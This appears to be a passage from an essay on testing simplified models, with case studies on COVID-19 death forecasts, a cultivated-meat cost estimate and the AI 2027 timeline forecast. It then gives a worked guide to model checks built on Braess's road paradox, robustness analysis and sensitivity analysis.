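The plateau lasts a long time because few people are catching the disease. At a fatality rate of 1 per cent, 71 deaths a day correspond to about 7,100 infections a day, so it takes around five months to infect a tenth of the 10 million. *S* is then 0.9, and the same equation gives 65 deaths a day. Delay complicates this, because people react to deaths from infections weeks earlier. When Weitz and colleagues added hospital stays of 7 to 28 days before death, deaths oscillated around the plateau, and longer stays produced bigger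 swings.

Deaths in many American states did decline much more slowly than they had risen in the spring of 2020. But when Weitz and colleagues checked their proposed cause against Google's data on people's movements in 17 states, it did not fit. In the simple model, people are most cautious when deaths peak, but in most of the states they had begun to move around more before the peak. A further version, which the researchers call a proof of concept, reproduced the observed pattern by assuming that people tire of staying at home but keep up other precautions such as masks. They added fatigue after the first model failed, so the better match is only weak evidence that fatigue caused the pattern.

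### Sixty-one models and the deaths that followed

During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected forecasts from dozens of teams, which made a much larger test possible. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths with actual deaths. The forecasts came from 61 models, covered 57 places between April 2020 and March 2021, and were made 1 to 20 weeks ahead.

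Rahmandad and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule, which predicts that deaths will stay at their latest level. The rule beat many of the models. They think it did well because people's reactions keep pulling the reproduction number back towards 1, where deaths stay level. Although the rule contains no epidemiology, it gives roughly the answer that including this missing feedback would have given.

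Assuming a fixed contact rate adds little error to a short forecast but a lot to a long one. Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others, about eight days later, and a modeller assumes that this will continue. If people's reactions immediately bring the number down to 1, the forecast will be 17 per cent too high after one week, nearly double the true figure after four weeks and about 24 times the true figure after 20 weeks. *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* (2021) describes fixed parameters as roughly valid for a week ahead but not for four weeks or more. About half the models in the CDC collection forecast only four weeks ahead.

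Rahmandad and colleagues then built their own small model, SEIRb, to test the effect of people's reactions. It has the four standard groups, an adjustment for the weather, and a contact rate that falls as the perceived risk of death rises. Before each forecast, they reset the number of infected people to match recent data. They removed these features one at a time and made 46,116 forecasts with each version.

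| Version of SEIRb | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | Better than the median forecast of all the models, and second best of the individual models beyond five weeks |
| Without people's reactions | Clearly worse than the median forecast and most individual models |
| Without resetting | Worse up to about eight weeks ahead, with little difference after that |
| Without weather | Worse, especially at longer range |

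Removing people's reactions did the most harm. This is good evidence that the feedback matters, but it probably overstates what real forecasters lost by leaving it out, because many of them adjusted future contact rates in other ways. Rahmandad and colleagues could identify only one model in the collection that contained the feedback, a later IHME model that assumed new restrictions once daily deaths passed 8 per million. That model and YYG-ParamSearch, in which they found no such feedback, were the two best at long range.

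SEIRb's designers also had the benefit of hindsight, because they built the model after the deaths had occurred. Epidemics in neighbouring states rose and fell together, so a model that got one winter peak right would score well in many states. The 46,116 forecasts therefore amount to far fewer independent tests. The comparison ends before vaccines and the Delta variant changed the course of the pandemic.

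### A tank with no room for liquid

In 2021, the Dutch consultancy CE Delft estimated what meat grown from animal cells would cost in 2030. The estimate could not yet be checked against the actual cost, but part of it turned out to conflict with geometry. It was commissioned by the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat. *TEA of cultivated meat* (2021) describes a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes a year and applies one improvement after another to see how close the cost can get to that of ordinary meat, about $2 a kilogram. The table gives the results from the original February 2021 report and the corrected November edition.

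| Improvement, added to those above it | Cost per kg, February | Cost per kg, November |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the lowest current prices and quantities | $149 | $150 |
| Cheaper growth factors | $116 | $116 |
| Cheaper proteins, and less of them | $17.42 | $17.72 |
| Investors wait 30 years for their money, not 4 | $7.74 | $8.04 |
| Four times as many cells per millilitre | $6.52 | removed |
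| Shorter production time | $5.74 | $7.16 |
| Larger cells | $5.66 | $6.43 |

Neil Dullaghan and Linch Zhang of the research group Rethink Priorities calculated how much of the tank the cells would fill. CE Delft started with 50 million cells per millilitre, each with a volume of 3,500 cubic micrometres. A millilitre is 10¹² cubic micrometres, so the cells take up 17.5 per cent of it. Four times as many cells would take up 70 per cent, and enlarging each of them to 5,000 cubic micrometres would bring the total to 100 per cent. Zhang later rounded the increase in cell size up to 1.5 times, which gives 105 per cent.

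Both figures are impossible, because cells need liquid around them to bring nutrients and oxygen. Identical spheres can't fill more than 74 per cent of a space, and the engineer David Humbird, who wrote a rival cost model, put the practical limit for animal cells at about 25 per cent. Zhang, who had no background in the field, found the error using only multiplication.

CE Delft had taken the denser cells and the larger cells from its parallel study of cultivated meat's environmental impact, which varied one input at a time. Larger cells alone would fill 25 per cent of the tank, and denser cells alone would fill 70 per cent. The second figure is well above Humbird's limit, but neither is obviously impossible. The contradiction appeared only when CE Delft combined the two changes, and the cost calculation had no constraint requiring the cells to fit in the tank. Risner and colleagues' cost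 model also has a completely full tank in its most optimistic scenario, but they acknowledged that this was biologically implausible.

Dullaghan and Zhang told CE Delft about the error. In the corrected edition, Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard (2021) call the combination "physically impossible" and remove the denser cells, but say their qualitative conclusions still stand. The lowest cost rose by 77 cents a kilogram. They had also used the price of an agricultural product for an ingredient that needed to be food grade, and correcting this accounted for 29 cents of the rise. The impossible tank had therefore lowered the estimated cost of the meat by only about 48 cents a kilogram.

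The effect was small because denser cells save mainly on the tanks in which cells multiply, and more than half of the plant's $450 million investment goes on the equipment in which they mature. Larger cells save on the same tanks, so they reduced the cost by only 8 cents in February, when denser cells had already made most of those tanks unnecessary, but by 73 cents in November. linch writes that the error made CE Delft's whole construction "worthless", which is too strong given how little the final cost changed. The corrected tank is still 25 per cent full, at Humbird's limit.

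Assuming that investors want no return breaks no physical law, but it changes the cost about three times as much as the impossible tank does. Recovering $450 million over 30 years without a return costs $15 million a year, or $1.50 per kilogram of meat. At 5 per cent interest the cost would be $2.93 per kilogram, $1.43 more. CE Delft argues that governments or investors who care about animals might accept no return. Dullaghan and Zhang doubt it, and calculation can't settle this question the way it settled the one about the tank.

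### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecast of AI progress came with public code, so outsiders could run it. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, tells a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors gave 2027 as their median date, but they argued it was plausible, using a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This means an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

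The simpler of the AI 2027 model's two methods uses time horizons, a measure from the AI-testing organization METR. An AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster towards the end. The model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives a probability of roughly 40 per cent to steady doubling and another 40 per cent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

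A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym worked out what this second curve implies, in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). Let *T* be the length of the first doubling and *α* the share by which each one shrinks. The time taken by *n* doublings is

*T* + *T*(1 − *α*) + *T*(1 − *α*)² + … = *T*[1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ]/*α*.

As *n* grows, the total approaches *T*/*α* = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. On this curve the AI completes infinitely many doublings in under four years, so its time horizon becomes infinite. Neither the starting horizon nor the level of ability that counts as superhuman appears in the formula. When titotal used the formula to calculate the time horizon in 2030, after the 45 months had passed, the result was a complex number.

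One of the two main forecasters put the threshold for a superhuman coder at a time horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach that threshold from two starting points, without counting any effect of AI speeding up its own development.

| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
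| 15 minutes | 10.0 | 44.8 months | 29.3 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.8 | 206 months | 44.6 months |

Fifteen nanoseconds is a sixty-billionth of 15 minutes. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years with steady doubling, but by only 15 months on the superexponential curve.

A Reddit user tried the same substitution in the full simulation, which draws its parameters at random and speeds up research as AI improves. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. The late median suggests that the starting ability affected some runs, probably those with steady doubling. But if the most likely date is still about a year away for an AI that can manage only 15 nanoseconds of work, that date can't come from evidence about what AI can do.

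titotal accepts that a curve can be a good approximation for a few years even if it breaks down later. The authors therefore needed a reason to expect this particular curve. They suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because it requires fewer new skills. Each of those steps is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the arithmetic fits. But titotal doubts the premise, since a year-long project usually needs someone with experience and an AI has far fewer examples of such projects to learn from. Neither side had measured how much harder the longer tasks are.

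The METR data available in 2025 were not enough to tell which forecast was right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite time horizon, while the other reaches a few months.

### What the code did

Other problems appeared when titotal compared the code with the authors' description of it. The "exponential" version also grew faster than exponentially, because the simulation applied the research speed-up to every version. When titotal ran that speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. One of the authors had estimated that AI tools were speeding up progress in algorithms by only 3 to 30 per cent.

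The authors preferred their other method, which first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Their write-up describes fitting a curve to past scores, but the code never uses the fit. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand, and these ranges differed from the fitted one. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said the fit had informed their judgement. At first titotal called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the charge after finding the hand-entered dates in one of its tables. However, titotal still thought the write-up would give readers the wrong impression.

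The authors had widely shared a graph as a picture of their forecast, but it did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, whereas the model used 10 per cent. Lifland compared the graph with runs of the simulation and agreed that it was not representative.

### The authors' reply

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo then paid titotal $500 for the mistakes it uncovered. They promised to correct the graph and the description of the "exponential" version, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said the critique would not move their median date much, but later added that the resulting changes might.

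Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed with titotal mainly about how to treat factors that nobody has measured. titotal wanted the model's structure to have either strong theoretical support or a good match with past data. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a forecast of AI progress can't leave out important factors just because data are missing, so forecasters have to use judgement. They considered their model the least bad one available and thought that publishing it opened their reasoning to criticism. The critique supports that last point, since titotal could not have found most of these problems without the code.

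A practical argument for publishing flawed forecasts is that people have to plan for AI somehow, and anyone who ignores the possibility of rapid progress is relying on an unstated forecast. This is a good reason to take precautions in case the early dates are right, but it doesn't make the model's probabilities more reliable. titotal objected most strongly to people making major life decisions because they had mistaken a rough model for rigorous research. Lifland conceded that the write-up had not said prominently how much depended on the authors' own choices, and that having so many adjustable numbers was a reason to distrust the forecast.

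Lifland had already prepared an update, which appeared in June 2025. It treated the 10 per cent as uncertain and moved the median dates to 2029 and 2030, but still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at roughly 25 to 40 per cent. It also gave superexponential growth a higher overall probability, but often delayed its start until AI could handle longer tasks. Lifland's reason was that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks feels much easier than going from 1-day to 10-day tasks. titotal thought the update improved on the original in some ways but found no new evidence for the shape of the curve.

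### Being right and having good reasons

The nanosecond test bears on whether the model supported its forecast, not on whether the forecast will prove right. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the authors will deserve credit for taking that date seriously, but their superexponential curve would still have given a similar date for a vastly weaker AI. Their other reasons for expecting rapid progress, such as the trend in METR's data and their general knowledge of the field, don't depend on that curve.

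We will also learn little about the model's quality from the date alone. Suppose one model gives superhuman coders a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a rival gives them 10 per cent. If they arrive by then, the evidence favours the first model by 3 to 1. If they don't, it favours the rival by only 90 to 70. Rahmandad and colleagues could compare COVID-19 models on hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but models of when superhuman coders will first arrive can be checked against only one date.

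New measurements of time horizons can further test the model, because titotal's two curves separate well before 2030. Faster growth would count against steady doubling at the old rate, but it would not by itself support the 10 per cent rule. AI that speeds up its own development could also cause faster growth, and the model already counts that effect separately.

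## How to check whether a simplified model captures the mechanism

Zhang used multiplication to find the impossible tank, and titotal used a school formula to find the curve that reaches infinity. Many useful checks on a simple model are about as easy, and it makes sense to start with the easiest.

In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a small road network that is good to practise on, because a sensible first answer about it is wrong. In a common version, 4,000 cars drive from Start to End every morning, either through A or through B. The stretches from Start to A and from B to End get crowded, and each takes *N*/100 minutes when *N* cars use it. The other two stretches, from A to End and from Start to B, are wide and always take 45 minutes. Drivers split evenly between the two routes, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

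The city now plans a link from A to B, so short that driving it takes no time. A driver could use it to combine the two crowded stretches, which take 20 minutes each. The trip would take 40 minutes, a saving of 25.

### State the question and list what is held fixed

The planner should first write down what the model is for. The answer of 40 minutes is correct for the first driver to try the link, but nobody has yet worked out how long the average commuter will take a month after the link opens. linch warns against letting "How can I find an answer to my question?" turn into "What can my model tell me about my question?" Stating the model's target and purpose reveals that swap, but doesn't show whether the model answers the question correctly.

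The next step is to list everything that could affect the outcome and mark what the model holds fixed. The 40-minute figure holds the number of cars and every other driver's route fixed. It also leaves out choices such as getting up earlier or taking the bus, which Stefan Flügel of the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics mentions in Science Norway's *Closing a road can reduce traffic*.

One of linch's rules helps with such a list: a cause that stays the same can't explain a result that changes. Shopkeepers' greed is a poor explanation of this year's price rises if they were just as greedy last year, though constant greed could still matter once competition weakens. The list will also have gaps. Even experienced mechanics underestimated the causes missing from a fault tree, so the planner should ask other people, including some who drive the route, what it leaves out.

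### Try extreme inputs

The 40-minute figure assumes that one car uses the link. If all 4,000 use it, each crowded stretch takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. This doesn't prove that everyone would use the link, but it shows the planner which of the fixed inputs to examine first. The nanosecond test of the AI forecast similarly used an input so extreme that the output should have changed enormously.

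In *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences*, Bouchaud (2023) discusses the Black–Scholes–Merton model, which sets prices for options. Options can serve as insurance against a fall in share prices. The model assumes that prices move without jumps, and it tells the insurer how to trade so as to carry no risk. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent. Checking the model against such a fall would have shown that it treats one as almost impossible. The model also leaves out the effect of the insurers' own trades. They sell as prices fall, which pushes prices down further, and Bouchaud thinks this feedback considerably amplified the crash.

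A model that fails at an extreme can still be useful. The standard law for springs, in which force is proportional to stretch, fails badly when someone squeezes a spring until its coils touch, but it works very well for small movements. The user has to know how close real cases come to the extreme. Share prices came closer than the option traders expected.

### Put the likeliest omitted input back

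In the road network, the input most likely to be missing is the other drivers' choice of route, since they can all see the same 25-minute saving. Suppose each driver picks the quickest route. With 4,000 cars in total, the stretch from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, so it is always quicker than the 45-minute stretch from Start to B. For the same reason, B to End is always quicker than A to End. Everyone therefore takes both crowded stretches and the link, and every trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85. Adding the link has made every trip 15 minutes longer, a result known as Braess's paradox.

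As with mistakes in tit-for-tat, one missing input reverses the conclusion, but here the reversal also depends on the total number of cars, *Q*. Without the link, a trip takes 45 + *Q*/200 minutes. With it, everyone uses the link as long as *Q* is at most 4,500, and a trip takes *Q*/50 minutes. The two times are equal when *Q* is 3,000, so the link shortens trips when there are fewer cars than that. Between 4,500 and 9,000 cars, some drivers return to the old routes and every trip takes 90 minutes. Above 9,000, nobody uses the link.

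| Cars | Trip without the link | Trip with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 min | 20 min |
| 2,000 | 55 min | 40 min |
| 3,000 | 60 min | 60 min |
| 4,000 | 65 min | 80 min |
| 4,500 | 67.5 min | 90 min |
| 6,000 | 75 min | 90 min |
| 9,000 | 90 min | 90 min |

This pattern also appears in other models. Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, prove for a broad class of networks that any set of routes that harms drivers at one level of traffic also helps them at some lower level. *The Braess Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022) reports a simulation of moving vehicles in which the shortcut helped when demand was low and lengthened trips by about 9 to 21 per cent when it was high.

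For the next item on the list, the planner can suppose that every extra minute of travel leads 40 of the 4,000 drivers to stay at home. With the link open, traffic then settles at about 3,670 cars and trips take 73 minutes. The link now adds 8 minutes to a trip instead of 15, but the delay can't disappear, however easily drivers give up. If trips took only 65 minutes, all 4,000 would want to drive again, and with that many cars, trips with the link open take 80 minutes.

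De-idealization tests only the inputs that somebody thought of. Whoever puts one back can also make mistakes, as the dispute over segregation showed.

### Change the story, then argue the other side

Dennett recommends "turning the knobs" on an intuition pump, which means varying its details to find out which ones the conclusion depends on. One detail to vary here is the link's travel time, since no real road takes zero minutes. If the link takes 10 minutes, drivers spread out until 3,500 cars use each crowded stretch, 3,000 of which also take the link. The link route then takes 35 + 10 + 35 = 80 minutes and the old routes take 35 + 45 = 80, so trips are as slow as with a zero-minute link. With 4,000 cars, any link that takes less than 25 minutes makes trips slower than they would be without it.

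The same effect occurs in a mechanical system with no drivers. A weight hangs from two springs, one below the other, joined by a short rope. A longer, slack rope connects the ceiling to the top of the lower spring, and another connects the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. If the lengths are right, cutting the short rope makes the weight rise, because each spring then carries half the load instead of all of it. The mathematics is the same as for the roads, so the effect doesn't depend on drivers' psychology.

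Varying the details of thought experiments helps identify those that persuade through an irrelevant detail. This test can also mislead, because a detail that looks incidental may be part of the mechanism, as the tank and electrodes may have been in Nozick's experience machine. It also can't reveal a cause that every version omits.

A harder exercise is to build an equally natural case for the opposite conclusion, as Norton did with the helicopter rotor. In Braess's road network, this only requires changing the number of cars. With 2,000 cars instead of 4,000, the new link cuts every trip from 55 minutes to 40. Someone who knew only one of these cases might conclude that new links generally help, or that they generally hurt. Comparing the two shows that the effect depends on the amount of traffic, so the traffic has to be counted.

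The same exercise is useful for claims about how common the paradox is. In *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, Moreira and Zverovich (2026) drew random parameters for Braess's network, with faster and slower classes of road. In their main set of simulations, fewer than 1 per cent of the networks could show the paradox at any level of traffic. They also cite a 2006 proof by Gregory Valiant and Tim Roughgarden that very large random networks almost certainly have some level of traffic at which removing some roads would help. Both results can be correct because they concern different imaginary networks. Neither is a rate for real roads, and Moreira and Zverovich say this about their own figures.

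### Derive a new prediction and collect the data

The best reason to trust a model is that it correctly predicts something its author didn't use to build it. If the network captures what happens in a city, opening the link should slow trips in the rush hour and speed them up at quiet times, even though the number of cars at each time of day stays the same. Drivers should also stop using the 45-minute stretches. Closing the link should reverse all these changes.

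The condition about the number of cars matters because new roads can also disappoint a planner by attracting extra driving, which is a different mechanism. To tell the two mechanisms apart, researchers need hourly travel times and car counts for every alternative route, before and after the change. They also need comparison roads that the change didn't affect.

Famous examples of the paradox often lack such data. Streetsblog NYC's *Seoul's New Heart* (2006) quotes a planner, Hwang, who says that car volumes dropped after Seoul shut one of three tunnels, and calls this a case of Braess's paradox. But the number of cars in Braess's network is fixed, and a drop in volume fits at least as well with people giving up some trips. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* describes six possible road closures in Boston that would reduce delays, but this effect was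 predicted by a model of drivers' choices, not observed. In Norway, Flügel consulted colleagues and concluded that the paradox had almost never appeared in their simulations, though he added that they had not looked for it. An exception was an extra motorway lane in Oslo, which a study in the early 1990s predicted would lengthen journeys.

Bou Sleiman (2024), in *Displacing Congestion*, gives an example of a proper test. In September 2016 Paris closed 3.3 kilometres of a riverside expressway that carried about 40,000 vehicles a day, all in one direction. Bou Sleiman used hourly readings from sensors in the road surface to compare roads running in that direction with similar roads running the opposite way. After the closure, average speeds on the substitute roads fell by about 17 per cent.

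The sensors on the ring road also counted 6 per cent fewer cars an hour, but cars were covering them for 11 per cent more of the time. The count fell because a jammed road lets fewer cars past. A planner who saw only the counts might have concluded that traffic had eased. Hwang's car volumes could also have fallen because of congestion.

Comparing places that have a feature with places that don't is usually weaker evidence. linch gives an example from the computer game StarCraft 2, in which some maps have a terrain feature that players think favours one side. That side wins about as often on maps without the feature. But designers adjust each map until the sides are balanced, so the results would be equal even if the feature mattered a lot. Comparisons of road networks can have the same problem, because planners adjust those too.

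### Robustness analysis and shared mistakes

When data are scarce, modellers often build several models and check whether they give the same result. The biologist Richard Levins defended this practice in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a living population contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

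Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the lies may not be independent. If one model in the set is true, whatever they all imply must be true as well. But modellers seldom know that any of their models is true, and false models can agree because they share a false assumption. In the road network, for example, if the wide stretches take 42 or 50 minutes instead of 45, the model with fixed routes still predicts a saving, of 22 or 30 minutes respectively. Once drivers can choose their routes, trips instead get longer by 18 or 10 minutes. A planner could produce dozens of models in this way that all agree and are all wrong because they keep routes fixed.

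The philosopher Michael Weisberg argued in 2006 that agreement between models helps modellers find the common structure that produces the result. They can then claim that if this structure is present and nothing interferes, the result will follow. They still need observations to tell whether a particular system has the structure.

Jonah Schupbach argued in 2018 that a further model or test adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water. He would have learned little from looking at more pollen. He looked at powdered glass and rock, which jiggled too, and this ruled out the idea that the particles moved because they were alive. By Schupbach's standard, changing 45 minutes to 50 adds almost no support. Letting the drivers choose is more useful because it tests the explanation a critic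 would propose.

These replies show how to use robustness analysis well, but they don't refute Orzack and Sober's main point that an assumption shared by all the models stays untested until somebody varies it or checks it against the real world.

Astronomers face the same difficulty with measurements. Several methods that use relatively nearby objects give an expansion rate for the universe of about 73 or 74 kilometers per second per megaparsec, while a calculation from the oldest light gives 67.4. Some cosmologists take the agreement among the nearby methods as a sign that the standard theory may be wrong. Gueguen (2022), in *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant*, argues that agreement can't establish this until researchers have searched thoroughly for errors they don't yet know about. Sometimes no second instrument is available. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the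 Event Horizon Telescope*, defend the first picture of a black hole on the grounds that several ways of processing the data gave much the same image. That is good evidence against a processing error, but weaker evidence against errors in the data that all the methods used.

### A robust result about predators and prey

The Volterra principle is a case where robustness analysis worked. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic fell sharply. The biologist Umberto D'Ancona noticed that sharks and their relatives rose from about 12 per cent of the catch at the port of Fiume in 1914 to 36 per cent in 1918, then fell back after the war. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations. Let *V* be the number of prey and *P* the number of predators:

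d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*, d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*.

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, *a* sets how often predators catch prey, and *b* sets how many new predators each catch supports. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, and their averages are *V* = *m*/(*ab*) for prey and *P* = *r*/*a* for predators. If fishing removes both kinds of fish at a rate *d*, then *r* falls to *r* − *d* and *m* rises to *m* + *d*, so on average there are more prey and fewer predators. With *r* = 1, *m* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, average prey increase by 40 per cent and average predators decrease by 20 per cent. Less fishing has the opposite effect, as at Fiume.

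The equations are crude. For example, they let the prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. In 2008 Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman showed that the result still holds when prey numbers are limited, and that it also appears in a simulation of individual animals that doesn't use these equations.

The figures from Fiume prompted the model, so they are a weak test of it. A better test came in the 1940s, when Californian citrus growers sprayed DDT. It killed the ladybirds that had kept a scale insect under control, and the scale insect multiplied. But the principle holds only if predators are what keeps the prey down. If a shortage of food limits the prey instead, spraying leaves fewer pests. All the models in the family assume that predators limit the prey, so a farmer has to check in the field whether they do.

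### Change inputs together

In a sensitivity analysis, many modellers vary the inputs one at a time. This misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another, including a large interaction in the road network.

| | 2,000 cars | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 55 min | 65 min |
| Link open | 40 min | 80 min |

Suppose a planner starts with 2,000 cars, no link and trips of 55 minutes. Opening the link alone shortens trips by 15 minutes, and doubling the traffic alone lengthens them by 10. A planner who adds these effects together would expect trips of 50 minutes if both things happen, but they would take 80 because the two changes interact. CE Delft's impossible tank also came from an interaction.

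A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and divides the variation in the output among them and their interactions. If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the average trip takes 60 minutes and the variance is 212.5. Traffic on its own accounts for 74 per cent of that variance, and the interaction between traffic and the link accounts for the other 26 per cent. The link on its own accounts for none, because the average is 60 minutes with or without it. An analyst who reported only each input's separate share would list the link as irrelevant, although it lengthens or shortens every trip by 15 minutes.

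The problem gets worse with more inputs. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) represents the possible combinations of inputs as a cube with one dimension per input. Someone who starts in the centre and changes one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half the cube when there are three inputs, but only a quarter of 1 per cent when there are ten.

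Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017, across 19 fields. Of the sensitivity analyses they could classify, 42 per cent varied one input at a time. This is harmless if the model is linear, meaning each input always has the same effect. But 57 papers, or 20 per cent, used the method on a clearly nonlinear model. In another 125 papers, the reviewers couldn't tell either what the method was or whether the model was linear. Excluding those unclear papers, 37 per cent had a flawed analysis. Counting them as flawed raises the share to 65 per cent.

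The review's title overstates its findings, since a poor method can still lead to a correct conclusion and the reviewers didn't rerun the models. But even the lowest figure is troubling for such highly cited papers. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers change one input at a time: a single change is easy to interpret, large joint changes are more likely to crash a program, and an honest analysis may produce a range too wide for the client's liking. Even a global analysis covers only the inputs already in the model, so it can't replace the list.

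### When to stop adding detail

A defender of simple models could object that nearly all these checks find something to add to the model, and that a model with everything in it would be as hard to understand as the city itself. This is why Levins thought biologists had to trade off generality, realism and precision. Someone also has to estimate a number for every added input, which gives a modeller with a favourite conclusion one more thing to adjust.

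Simple models can also be much more accurate than one would expect. Redish (2020), in *Using math in physics*, describes dropping balls of equal size from a height of three metres. Wood and aluminium balls land at almost the same moment as an iron one, although one might expect wood to land somewhere between iron and Styrofoam, which lands noticeably later. Air resistance makes a visible difference only when a ball weighs less than a few per cent as much as the iron one. A student who included air resistance from the start would do a lot of extra work and learn less about gravity.

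Redish advises starting with the simplest model and then judging what it needs. Sometimes that is a second simple model. Veit (2019) argues in *Model Pluralism* that scientists nearly always need several models of the same thing, because no single model serves every purpose. The two versions of the road network fit this view, since the one with fixed routes is right for the first driver to try the link and the one with free choice is right for the commuters a month later.

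A workable rule is to add an input if some plausible value of it would change the decision, and to stop when no input left on the list would. Drivers' choice of route belongs in the model because including it turns a saving of 25 minutes into a loss of 15. If the city only wants to know whether the link would speed up the morning drive, the planner can leave out the trips that people give up, and say so, because they make the loss smaller but can't remove it.

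The rule also shows which numbers are worth measuring. If forecasts of morning traffic run from 3,500 to 4,500 cars, the link does harm across the whole range, and a better forecast wouldn't change the decision. If they run from 2,500 to 3,500, the city should count cars before building. When nobody can measure an input that would change the decision, the planner should give a conditional answer: the link will help if fewer than 3,000 cars use the network and do harm if between 3,000 and 9,000 do.
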